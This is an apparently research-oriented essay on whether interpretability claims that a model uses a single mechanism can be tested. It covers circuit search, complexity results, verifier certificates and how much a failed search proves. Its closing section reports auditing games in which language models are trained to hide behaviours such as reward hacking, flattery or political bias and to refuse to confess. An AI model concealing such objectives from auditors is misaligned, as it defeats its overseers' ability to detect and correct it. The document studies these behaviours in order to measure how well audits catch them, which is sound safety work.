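The networks look very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of its neuron pictures show a pattern that doesn't appear in an earlier layer. The trained copy has far more patterns, most of them irregular, and symmetry appears only at the output.

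Kumar and colleagues also changed individual weights. In the Picbreeder network, this often produced an orderly change, such as opening the mouth. In the copy, it distorted the skull and usually broke the symmetry. We would expect these results if the Picbreeder network draws both sides from one shared pattern and the copy draws each side separately, so they are reasonable evidence of two mechanisms.

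Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the copy has tidy features spread across many neurons, which looking at single neurons would miss. They looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions. The copy still looked disordered, and the Picbreeder network still changed in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast in two other pictures. The evidence is mostly visual. They chose which weight changes to print, aiming for ones that were representative and showed both networks at their best, and published the rest.

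Restarting gradient descent might never have produced the Picbreeder network. It came from a search with no fixed target, in which people followed whatever looked interesting. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) repeated the process with AI models choosing the pictures (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*). They didn't try to reproduce the quality of the networks' internals, so their study doesn't show whether that quality required human choices.

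### What happens when the networks learn something new

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether networks with the same output respond differently to further training. They built one network by hand to compute |*x*| as max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), and trained others to fit the same function. Next, they trained every network on positive inputs only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built network forgot much less than the others, provided the slope changed in small steps.

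The Picbreeder networks also forgot less than gradient-trained ones on four changes that suited their structure, such as opening the skull's mouth. Every network forgot badly when the new target was an X painted on one side of the skull. The four suitable targets came from changing a single weight in the Picbreeder networks, which might have made them easier for those networks to learn. But the advantage persisted when an image-editing model generated new targets, though not equally for all of them.

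In these results, the internal difference shows up in behaviour only after more training. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the best gradient-trained networks were larger and deeper than the Picbreeder ones, but copies with the Picbreeder networks' architecture forgot even more.

Changing the loss can also make gradient descent produce more regular internals. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity, and rewarded the first when its activity was easy to compress. A network trained with this reward drew almost the same butterfly as one trained without it, but its hidden patterns followed the butterfly's structure more closely. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with the fastest version of the method also generalised in about one-twelfth as many training steps.

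A diversity-seeking search could train a new network to match an existing network's output on every input, with a penalty for similar hidden activity. The measure of similarity would have to ignore the order of the neurons, or the search could avoid the penalty by shuffling them.

### Policies that take the same actions

It is harder to confirm that models behave the same when they take a series of actions in a world with some randomness. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) solved this for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 networks to copy one optimal policy, changing only the random seed. They then used a program to work out every state each network could reach and every action it would take there. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always succeeded.

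Gross and colleagues ranked ten input features by how sensitive each of 82 networks was to them, and found that many of the networks had different rankings. They take this as evidence that the networks differ internally, but it is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. In the 21 rankings they print, "done" always comes first and fuel is always second or third, with most of the variation lower down. "Done" is apparently a flag for the end of the episode. If so, it has the same value whenever the taxi still has a move to make, so a network's sensitivity to it reveals little about how the network chooses a move.

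They then gave five of the networks more jobs. The table shows each one's probability of completing them all.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |

Networks that were indistinguishable on tasks with five jobs clearly differed on tasks with seven. This matters to anyone relying on tests, but the difference could arise without five different mechanisms. One of the inputs is the number of completed jobs, which goes beyond its training values in the longer tasks. Small differences in weights could then make networks with the same mechanism fail at different points.

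### Two versions of GPT-2 small

The closest comparison in a language model is in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026). Starting from GPT-2 small, Elimadi trained several versions on the same billion tokens in the same order. One had ordinary training. The others had adversarial training, in which an attack alters the numbers that represent each token to raise the model's error, and the model learns to predict well despite these changes. All of them chose the right name on IOI between 99.4% and 99.6% of the time.

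Elimadi ranked the edges of each model by their estimated effect on IOI, and counted how many of the top edges a circuit needed to reach a given faithfulness. These are the results for the ordinary model and the most robust one:

| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

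Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the counts are approximate. The gap at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models that passed Elimadi's checks, and in a pair trained on different text.

Models with the same IOI accuracy can have very different circuit sizes, but this doesn't by itself show that their mechanisms differ. The ordinary model may use the same algorithm as the robust one and spread the last part of the effect over thousands of weak edges. The models are also matched only on IOI accuracy. On the year-completion task, the ordinary model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, where 0 means no ability.

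The Picbreeder comparison is the best of the three as evidence against the claim that behaviour determines mechanism, because the output matches on every input and the internal difference affects both sides of the picture in a predictable way. The two algorithms for modular addition are a similar case, but the dispute about the level of description applies to them.

### From one model to another

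Suppose a safety argument is about model A, and a search produces model B, which behaves like A but has a different mechanism. B shows that A's behaviour alone isn't enough to determine A's mechanism. It doesn't show that A contains B's mechanism, and it doesn't weaken evidence from examining A directly.

B therefore weakens absence arguments more than removal arguments, because absence arguments rely on detectors built from other models or examples, whereas removal arguments depend only on what A contains.

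How likely A is to have B's mechanism depends partly on how researchers obtained B. If 10 of 100 ordinary training runs produced the mechanism, and A came from another such run, A would have about a 10% chance of having it. In the colour experiment, every ordinary run learned the corner rule and the top-middle rule appeared only under a penalty, so the existence of the top-middle rule gives little reason to expect it in a network with ordinary training. An estimate from repeated training runs would be unreliable if the developer had picked A from many candidates because it passed certain tests, since the selection might favour one mechanism.

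A shared training history can narrow the gap further. When two models start from the same checkpoint, a component of one, such as head 7 in layer 10, usually has an obvious counterpart in the other. Researchers can then keep only the edges in A that match B's circuit, with A's own weights, and ablate everything else. If the result passes the quality test, A contains a working version of the circuit, but the test doesn't show whether the intact model uses it.

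Elimadi's models would suit this test. If the robust model's 2,000 edges also reached 95% faithfulness in the ordinary model, the ordinary model would have a much smaller circuit than the 16,000-edge one Elimadi's method found. This is possible because the method adds edges in order of estimated effect, which need not give the smallest circuit. If the test failed, saved checkpoints from B's training could help show when B's circuit began to work.

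Closeness in weights is less useful by itself, partly because reordering neurons changes it. Lehman and Stanley's work suggests another reason. They also added spare neurons to Picbreeder networks, with outgoing weights so close to zero that the pictures hardly changed. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot in later training. They attribute this to new features that training built from the spare neurons. If they are right, two networks that start with nearly the same computation can develop different ones after a modest amount of training.

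Researchers need a way to compare models without a common ancestor that doesn't depend on matching components. Sun and Toneva's congruity score is one candidate, though a high score between A and B would be more informative than a low one.

### Fixing the explanation during training

If ordinary training doesn't determine which mechanism a model learns, developers could train models in a way that does. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs make this argument in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They point out that even a perfect explanation of a finished model describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, and that another training run could need a different explanation.

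Their model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of concepts between the main network and the output. The team fixed a library of more than 33,000 named concepts before training. The score for each possible next token *y* is then exactly

ℓ(*y*) = Σ꜀ φ꜀(*y*) + ρ(*y*)

where φ꜀(*y*) is the contribution of concept *c* and ρ(*y*) is whatever the concepts don't account for. The model also learns to work with missing tokens during training, so removing a token to measure its effect doesn't put the model in an unfamiliar situation. Every run of this procedure gives different weights but the same form of explanation.

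The loss in performance seems moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction training, the concept layer accounted for 89% of its predictions by the team's measure, but that layer includes unnamed concepts as well as named ones.

This settles the mechanism only for the final step, in which the model adds up the concepts' contributions. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. The main network still has to work out which concepts apply, and two training runs could do that by different mechanisms. The design also doesn't force two runs to credit the same concepts for the same output. A concept can also carry more information than its label suggests. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" might contain hidden information about gender,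 which people relying on the label would miss.

Developers can instead rule out particular mechanisms. Ross and colleagues first designed their mask for this purpose, with an expert marking the features a model shouldn't use. When they masked the grey patches in the digit images from the start, the network's test accuracy matched that of a network trained without patches. The method requires someone who knows about the unwanted mechanism and can identify the inputs it uses.

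## Which measures of difference can be computed

A search for dissimilar solutions may compare thousands of candidates, so it needs a measure of difference that is quick to compute. But single-mechanism claims are about differences in computation, which the quick measures capture only indirectly.

### Three networks for one function

Three small networks that compute the absolute value |*x*| show how the measures go wrong. Each has two hidden neurons and a direct connection from input to output.

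- *P* computes max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), with one neuron for each term.
- *P*′ is *P* with its two neurons in the opposite order.
- *Q* computes 2 max(0, *x*) − *x*. It has the same neurons as *P*, but it doubles the first, ignores the second, and subtracts *x* through the direct connection.

A good measure would be zero between *P* and *P*′ and positive between *P* and *Q*. Weight distance instead places *P*′ farther from *P* than *Q* is. The incoming weights are (1, −1) in *P* and *Q* and (−1, 1) in *P*′. The outgoing weights are (1, 1) in *P* and *P*′ and (2, 0) in *Q*. The direct connection is 0 in *P* and *P*′ and −1 in *Q*. The distance from *P* is therefore √8, about 2.8, for *P*′, which is only a reordered copy, and √3, about 1.7, for *Q*, which does different arithmetic.

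The *n* neurons in a layer can be arranged in *n*! orders without changing the function the network computes. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and therefore more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ orderings, so a search that rewards weight distance could keep returning shuffled copies of one network. Matching each neuron to its closest counterpart before measuring distance would fix the comparison of *P* with *P*′, but it wouldn't help with a copy that doubles a neuron's incoming weights and halves its outgoing ones, which also leaves the function unchanged.

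The costs in this table leave out training the models and finding the circuits.

| Measure | Formula or procedure | Can gradients optimise it? | Cost per comparison | A pair it misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ | Yes | One pass over the weights | *P* and *P*′: far apart, same computation |
| Edge overlap (IoU) | Shared edges ÷ edges in either circuit | Only if adjustable numbers replace on and off | One pass over the edges | {*v*₂, *v*₄} and {*v*₃, *v*₅} in the six-node XOR network: no overlap, same arithmetic |
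| Input gradients | Σₓ ∇*g*₁(*x*) · ∇*g*₂(*x*) | Yes, with second derivatives | A forward and a backward pass of each model per input | *P* and *Q*: same gradients, different arithmetic |
| Disagreement in predictions | Share of inputs with different answers | Yes, with probabilities in place of answers | One run of each model per input | The two skull networks: same picture, different internals |
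| Similarity of representations | ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² ÷ (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖) | Yes | One run of each model per input, plus matrix products | *P* and *Q*: same hidden activity, used differently |
| Effects of interchange interventions | Average gap between the outputs after the same swap in both models | Yes, once we have matched their components | One extra run of each model per swap | *P* and *Q*, if we swap only the final output |
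| Difference of algorithm | State both algorithms and find an intervention for which they predict different results | No | Mostly human work | Two copies of one XOR network, if their formulas differ only in which value they label 0 |

In the formula for representations, *X* and *Y* are the two models' hidden activity, with a row per input, a column per neuron, and each column's average subtracted. The result is 1 if a rotation and a change of scale turn one model's activity into the other's, so reordering neurons has no effect. It is also 1 for *P* and *Q*, because their neurons behave identically and the formula doesn't include how the output depends on them.

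Interchange interventions do separate *P* from *Q*. Suppose we run both on *x* = 2 but give the second neuron the value it has when *x* = −3, which is 3. *P* then outputs 5, while *Q* still outputs 2. The same swap in *P*′ gives 0, so we have to match neurons across networks before comparing outputs. The swap also puts *P* in a state that no input produces, because at least one of its neurons is zero on every input. A fourth network could take the larger of the two values instead of adding them. It would agree with *P* on every input and differ only after swaps like this one. Whether that makes it a second mechanism is debatable.

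Chen and colleagues' repulsion loss already optimises edge overlap with gradients. But low overlap can result merely from the choice of examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing a concept's examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

Comparing algorithms comes closest to testing whether a model computes a behaviour in only one way, but someone has to propose the algorithms. Sun and Toneva describe top-down methods as starting with a list of algorithms the model might be implementing, so these methods can't identify an algorithm that isn't on the list.

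### Why exact answers are hard to compute

We could ask a computer to list every circuit or prove that there is only one, instead of rewarding differences. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how hard questions like these are for MLPs. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the full network's output by itself.

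Complexity theory is the study of how quickly the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A method counts as fast if that number grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Trying every subset of *n* neurons takes 2ⁿ steps, which is more than a billion at *n* = 30.

Suppose we want to find a sufficient circuit of at most *k* neurons for one input. We can check a proposed circuit by running it once. Problems whose solutions we can check quickly form the class NP. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) note in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that computer scientists strongly believe no such method exists.

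Finding a small circuit that works on every input is harder still, because running a proposed circuit once no longer shows whether it works on all of them. A network with 100 on/off inputs has about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and the circuit might fail on any of them. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class above NP, so it would probably stay hard even if we had a machine that solved NP problems instantly.

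The search remains hard even when limited to small circuits in shallow networks. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 neurons from 1,000, and trying every choice of *k* neurons from *n* takes roughly *n*ᵏ steps. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out any method whose running time rises only moderately with *n*, even if it is allowed to rise steeply with both *k* and the network's depth.

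Counting the sufficient circuits for one input is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, where even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete. An exact count would settle uniqueness, but we only need to know whether there is a second circuit. The count can also exceed one simply because adding an irrelevant neuron to a sufficient circuit usually gives another. Counting only minimal circuits, which contain no smaller sufficient circuit, avoids this but is also #P-complete.

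### Necessary circuits

The query for a "necessary circuit" comes closest to a query for uniqueness. Adolfi and colleagues informally describe a necessary circuit as the neurons that are part of every circuit for a behaviour. Formally, they use a looser definition, in which a set *S* is necessary if every sufficient circuit contains at least one neuron from *S*. The two definitions agree only when a single neuron is enough to form such a set.

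In the six-node XOR network, {*v*₁} and {*v*₂, *v*₄} are both faithful circuits and share no nodes, so no node belongs to every faithful circuit. But {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃} is necessary in the formal sense, because every faithful circuit contains *v*₁ or exactly one of *v*₂ and *v*₃. A network with two mechanisms can therefore have a necessary circuit.

The looser definition may be more useful for safety, because a removal argument requires breaking every sufficient circuit, including undiscovered ones, and ablating all of *S* does this. But finding a necessary circuit of limited size is NP-hard, whether it has to cover one input or all of them. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and no fast method can guarantee a set close to the smallest.

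### Questions with fast answers

Some weaker questions are tractable. For one input, we can quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a working circuit with at least one component whose removal breaks it. We put the components in some order and consider removing the first one, the first two, and so on. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more component breaks a working circuit. Binary search finds such a point by testing the halfway mark, then repeating on the half that must contain one. With 32,000 components, this takes about 15 runs. The resulting circuit may still contain many components that we could remove without breaking it.

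Finding neurons that respond to a given concept is also fast. If we choose a small set of neurons, we can check whether the model still produces the same output after we remove any combination of them, up to a limited number. The work grows exponentially only with the size of the chosen set, so Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons.

Worst-case hardness means that no fast method works on every network, but a fast method may still work on the ones we care about. The one-input version of the circuit problem translates efficiently into a logical formula, and programs that solve such formulas often do well in practice. Researchers don't expect the all-inputs version to have such a translation. Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for structure in learned weights that could distinguish easy networks from hard ones. Difficulty also depends on the type of model. Barceló and colleagues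 studied the related problem of checking whether some of an input's features are enough to fix a model's answer, and found that it is fast for decision trees but hard for MLPs.

### Proving that a circuit is faithful

Hadad and colleagues address the all-inputs problem with a neural network verifier, a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the region or to find an input that violates it, but it may run out of time before doing either.

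One test places the circuit beside the full network, gives both the same input, and uses a verifier to check that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ across a region of inputs. This region consists of small neighbourhoods around a few images, in which each pixel value can shift by up to ε. A second test holds the images fixed and lets the components outside the circuit take any values that a region of inputs can produce, instead of setting them to zero or an average.

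They then ran greedy removal, calling the verifier at every step. The table gives the average time per circuit. Its last column shows how often circuits from ordinary greedy removal, which checks only the sample images, passed the first test.

| Images | Components | Time with varying inputs | Time with varying outside values | Ordinary circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways | 8 filters | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 9.5% |
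| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 17 minutes | 48 minutes | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 72 filters | 50 minutes | 90 minutes | 46.5% |

The paper gives the digit network's size as 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34. Ordinary greedy removal took under half a second on average, and its circuits were usually about the same size. Verifiers can handle moderately large image networks, but Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that transformers remain a major challenge.

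### Blocking sets

Greedy removal can miss the smallest circuit, so Hadad and colleagues also use blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components that includes at least one component from every faithful circuit. If the test is monotone, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit fail, we can identify a blocking set with one test. We remove the group from the full model and test what remains. If the remainder fails, every circuit inside it must fail too, so the group is a blocking set.

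Every faithful circuit therefore shares at least one component with every blocking set. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. Likewise, the smallest set that shares a component with every faithful circuit is the smallest blocking set. With a monotone test, blocking sets are thus the same as necessary circuits in the formal sense.

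```
blocking ← empty list
for t = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    for each set S of t components with no known blocking set inside it:
        if the model without S fails the test: add S to blocking
    C ← a smallest set that shares a component with every set in blocking
    if C passes the test: return C
```

If *C* fails, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues ran this only on the digit network, for 50 images and for blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some runs returned a circuit that passed and was therefore provably the smallest. Even at this scale, each image required thousands of verifier calls, which they divided among 14 processes. The digit network has about 6,600 sets of up to three neurons, while 32,000 edges would give more than five trillion sets of up to three edges.

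### A certificate that no alternative exists

Uniqueness is easy to certify with a monotone test, though Hadad and colleagues don't discuss it. We remove each component from the full model in turn and let *N* be the set of components whose removal makes the test fail. Every faithful circuit must contain all of *N*, because a circuit missing one of these components is part of a reduced model that fails the test, so by monotonicity it fails too.

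We then test *N* by itself. If it passes, it is the only minimal circuit, and every other faithful circuit is *N* with extra components.

If *N* fails, there are at least two minimal circuits, and we can find two of them. Greedy removal gives the first, which must contain some component *c* outside *N*. The full model still passes without *c*, so greedy removal starting from the model without *c* gives a minimal circuit that doesn't contain *c*.

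For *n* components, reaching the verdict takes *n* + 1 tests, and finding the pair takes at most about 2*n* more. The main difficulty is now running each test, because it requires a proof that covers a whole region. If a test runs out of time, the verdict remains open. On the CIFAR-10 network, 31% of the evaluations with varying outside values were left out because of timeouts.

Even when *N* fails, it limits how different two circuits can be. If each has at most *s* components, their overlap is at least |*N*| / (2*s* − |*N*|). With 20 components in *N* and at most 24 in each circuit, the overlap is at least 71%. If *N* contains even one component, the two circuits cannot be disjoint.

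### When the certificate is misleading

Zero ablation isn't monotone, and using it here can falsely certify that a minimal circuit is unique. In the six-node network, removing any one of *v*₁ to *v*₅ breaks the output, and those five nodes together pass. The procedure would return them as the only minimal circuit, although the network has five minimal circuits under zero ablation ({*v*₁} and four pairs).

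Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotone if the region that supplies the outside values includes the region of inputs and if components' values mix freely. Free mixing means that if one input gives the first component some value and another input gives the second component some value, a single input can produce both. The second condition is very demanding because the first layer's values determine the second layer's, so the two layers can't mix freely unless the second never varies.

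A stricter test could enforce free mixing. It would give each component a range wide enough to contain any value it could take while earlier components vary over their own ranges, and let everything outside the circuit vary independently. Adding a component to a circuit only replaces a free choice with a value the test already covered, so the test is monotone.

But this test also hides redundancy. The nodes *v*₂ and *v*₃ cancel because they always agree. Once they can vary independently, {*v*₁} and {*v*₂, *v*₄} both fail. The only minimal circuit now contains all five nodes, and the certificate is valid. The new test rejects all five of the minimal circuits that zero ablation allowed in the same network.

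*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a similar result about which inputs a system needs. When every combination of inputs can occur, the individually necessary inputs always form the only minimal sufficient set. In one of the paper's examples, a controller has two hazard sensors and must brake when both read 0 and continue when both read 1. If no other readings occur, either sensor is enough, so there are two minimal sufficient sets. If the sensors can also disagree, and one of those readings requires steering, the controller needs both.

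The same reasoning applies to components that feed directly into the output. If we require exact agreement and allow free mixing, the minimal circuit is unique in every such network, so the certificate gives no evidence about redundancy. Allowing a tolerance δ can make alternatives possible again. Suppose δ is 1.5, and leaving out either of two components can shift the output by up to 1, while leaving out both can shift it by 2. Then we can leave out either one but not both.

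Covering more inputs can also limit how much alternative circuits can differ. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε from 0.005 to 0.05, the average provable circuit in the digit network grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8. Any two circuits with 29 of the 34 neurons must share at least 24. In another digit classifier, which divides each image into 16 blocks, Simas found that 11 blocks preserved every decision on 510 held-out inputs, but that 15 were necessary to cover all possible inputs. A uniqueness certificate should therefore state the region and the rule for values outside the circuit, and it can rule out a redundant backup only if that rule would have allowed one.

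### A cheap search followed by a costly check

The measures that take the least compute to optimise are mostly poor at detecting the differences that matter for safety. Weight distance is the worst because reordering a network's neurons can increase it without changing the computation. Disagreement in predictions can't distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Edge overlap and similarity of representations can suggest candidate solutions but don't show that their computations differ.

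For a specific safety claim, we can often replace the general measure with a more relevant one. We could challenge a monitoring argument by searching for inputs on which the behaviour occurs while the monitored signal stays low, and a removal argument by searching for a second circuit that works while the first is ablated. We could challenge an absence argument by training models to show the behaviour and penalising them for triggering the detector. Gradients can help optimise all three, at least approximately, and none requires a general definition of when two mechanisms differ. Training against the detector may produce mechanisms that ordinary training never would, so it tests the detector more than any particular model.

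Whatever measure the search uses, a stricter test can then check the candidates. The results from Hadad and colleagues suggest that this is workable for small networks, although most candidates found with little compute will fail. In the test with varying inputs, each verifier call took roughly 20 to 40 seconds (the average running time divided by the number of components), so checking 100 candidates would take between half an hour and a little over an hour. With varying outside values, the two larger networks needed about 60 to 75 seconds per call, so the same check would take around two hours.

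Many failed candidates may also be close to passing. In the digit network with ε at 0.01, the provable circuits had an average of 4.1 neurons that the ordinary circuits lacked, while the ordinary circuits had only 0.8 that the provable ones lacked. Adding a few components and testing again could therefore take less computation than starting over. When the verifier finds an input on which a candidate fails, we can add that input to the samples used in the sample-based search.

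No verifier can yet do this for a large language model, so researchers would instead test each candidate with an intervention for which the two proposed algorithms predict different results. This takes far more human work, so they could check only a short list.

A resource-intensive check can reject false alternatives, but it can't recover real ones that the search missed. A search that starts from *P* and rewards different input gradients gets no reward for finding *Q*, whose gradients are the same. Running separate searches with different measures would reduce the risk of missing real alternatives, unless the measures all miss the same ones. Input gradients, disagreement in predictions and similarity of representations all fail to distinguish *P* from *Q*, so combining them would not help.

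## What a failed search shows

How much a failed search should raise our confidence in a single-mechanism claim depends on the search's detection power, *d*, and our prior probability that an alternative exists, *p*. Detection power is the chance that the search finds an alternative if one exists.

### The basic rule

If half of 1,000 models contain an alternative mechanism, a search with a detection power of 0.9 finds it in 450 of those 500 models and misses it in 50. The search also finds nothing in the 500 models without one, so it fails 550 times, and an alternative exists in 50 of those cases, or 9%. With a detection power of only 0.2, the search misses 400 alternatives and fails 900 times, so an alternative exists in 44% of the failed searches.

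In general, the probability that an alternative exists after a failed search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The numerator is the chance that an alternative exists and the search misses it. The denominator is the total chance of finding nothing, *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1 − *pd*.

| Before the search | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
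| *p* = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Someone who thinks that trained networks usually contain redundant mechanisms should start with a high *p*, and would need a detection power of nearly 0.99 for a failed search to bring that probability below 10%.

If ten searches each have a detection power of 0.2 and their failures are independent, their combined power is 0.89. But if every search finds the same fifth of all alternatives, their combined power is still 0.2.

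A failed search also makes the alternatives that it can't find more likely. Suppose there is a 40% chance of an alternative that the search finds nine times in ten, a 10% chance of one that it can't find at all, and a 50% chance of neither. After the search fails, the probability of the first falls to 6%, and the probability of the second rises to 16%. Navies use the same calculation to look for sunken ships. If they search shallow water and don't find the ship, it is more likely to be in deep water, where the sonar works badly.

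### Severe tests

Mayo (2025), a philosopher of statistics, reaches a similar conclusion in *Severe Testing* without using prior probabilities. In her account, data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and probably would have agreed less well if it were false. A failed search always agrees with the hypothesis that no alternative exists, but it meets the second condition only if *d*, the probability that the search would have found an existing alternative, is high.

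Mayo's account also explains why one failed search can support some claims better than others. In her main example, the average of 100 measurements of water temperature has a standard error of one degree. Suppose the average is 150.5 degrees Fahrenheit. If the true temperature were 153 degrees, the average would have been higher than this 99% of the time, so we have good evidence that the water is cooler than 153. If the true temperature were 151, the average would have been higher only 69% of the time, so the evidence that the water is cooler than 151 is much weaker. Similarly, a failed search might be good evidence against a second circuit that shares no edges with the first, but poor evidence against one that shares half of them.

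Mayo argues against researchers who want to replace significance tests with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. This dispute matters less than usual for a failed search, because both methods depend on the detection power, *d*. The Bayes factor in favour of "no alternative" is 1/(1 − *d*), which is 10 when *d* is 0.9. The methods differ over *p*, which Mayo leaves out because severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. If *p* is 0.99 and *d* is 0.9, the claim passes a fairly severe test but is still 91% likely to be false. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to consider that probability.

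Two of Mayo's warnings apply to searches. One concerns selective reporting. Suppose an alternative exists, and a researcher runs ten independent searches, each with a 90% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one search fails is 65%. If the researcher then publishes only a failed search, readers will think the claim survived a test that had a 90% chance of exposing the alternative, when the whole procedure had only a 35% chance. A careful Bayesian would also want to see the other nine results.

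The other warning is against comparing a claim with only one rival. Seeing one white swan rules out the hypothesis that all swans are black, so "90% of swans are white" looks infinitely better by comparison. But one swan hardly tests the 90% figure, because the true figure could still be 30% or 60%. Similarly, a search restricted to disjoint circuits can rule out a disjoint alternative, but it can't show that the model has only one mechanism.

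### Planting a second mechanism

To measure the search's detection power, we can build models that contain a known alternative and count how often the search finds it. We can't measure it on natural alternatives, because we don't know which models contain them.

Researchers can already build networks with known circuits. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. *InterpBench* (2024) presents 86 transformers whose known circuits come from training, which makes them more like ordinary networks. The training rewards a network when interchange interventions change its output as a chosen program predicts, and penalises it when components outside the intended circuit affect the output. In tests on these transformers, Conmy and colleagues' program identified the true circuits much better than an older method called subnetwork probing, and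 about as well as a method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients.

These networks can't measure how well a search finds a second mechanism, because their training tries to ensure that they have only one. They would make good controls, since a search that reports two mechanisms in them is probably raising a false alarm. To measure detection power, researchers could extend the method:

1. Train a network to carry out two different programs for the same task in separate components, so that either one is enough to give the right answer.
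2. Ablate each circuit in turn to confirm that the other still works.
3. Find an intervention that separates the two mechanisms.
4. Mix these networks with single-mechanism controls, and give them to a team that doesn't know which is which.
5. Count the planted alternatives that the team finds and the false alarms it raises.

If a search finds all *k* planted alternatives, we can be 95% confident that its detection power is at least *d*, where *d*ᵏ = 0.05, because a search with lower power would have had less than a 5% chance of finding them all. The table gives this bound for several results, including one from a search that did not find them all.

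| Planted alternatives found | 95% lower bound on *d* |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.37 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.61 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.72 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

The two-rule control by Bayat Makou and colleagues comes close to such a test, although each of its prompts required only one of the rules. Their method distinguished the rules in all six networks, but six successes show only that its detection power is at least 0.61.

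### Auditing games

Auditing games apply the same idea to whole language models. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another tries to find out what it is. The flaw is a behaviour or an objective, not a second mechanism for a known behaviour, so success rates in these games don't carry over directly to searches for circuits, but they show how much detection power can vary.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered a model's hidden reward-hacking objective in a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. If we treat the teams as independent, this result is consistent with a detection power as low as 0.25. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic reports that an AI agent given the same problem solved it 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Ten fully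 independent agents, each with a 13% success rate, would have a 75% chance of at least one success. But the agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and a pooled investigation also has to pick the right answer from many wrong ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison more systematic. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in two ways, on example conversations or on documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. This produced 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

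The audits' success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. If *p* is 0.5, a failed audit lowers it to 0.33 for the easiest combination and 0.44 for the hardest. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest models. On the hardest, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Measuring detection power only on the easiest models would have greatly overestimated it for the others.

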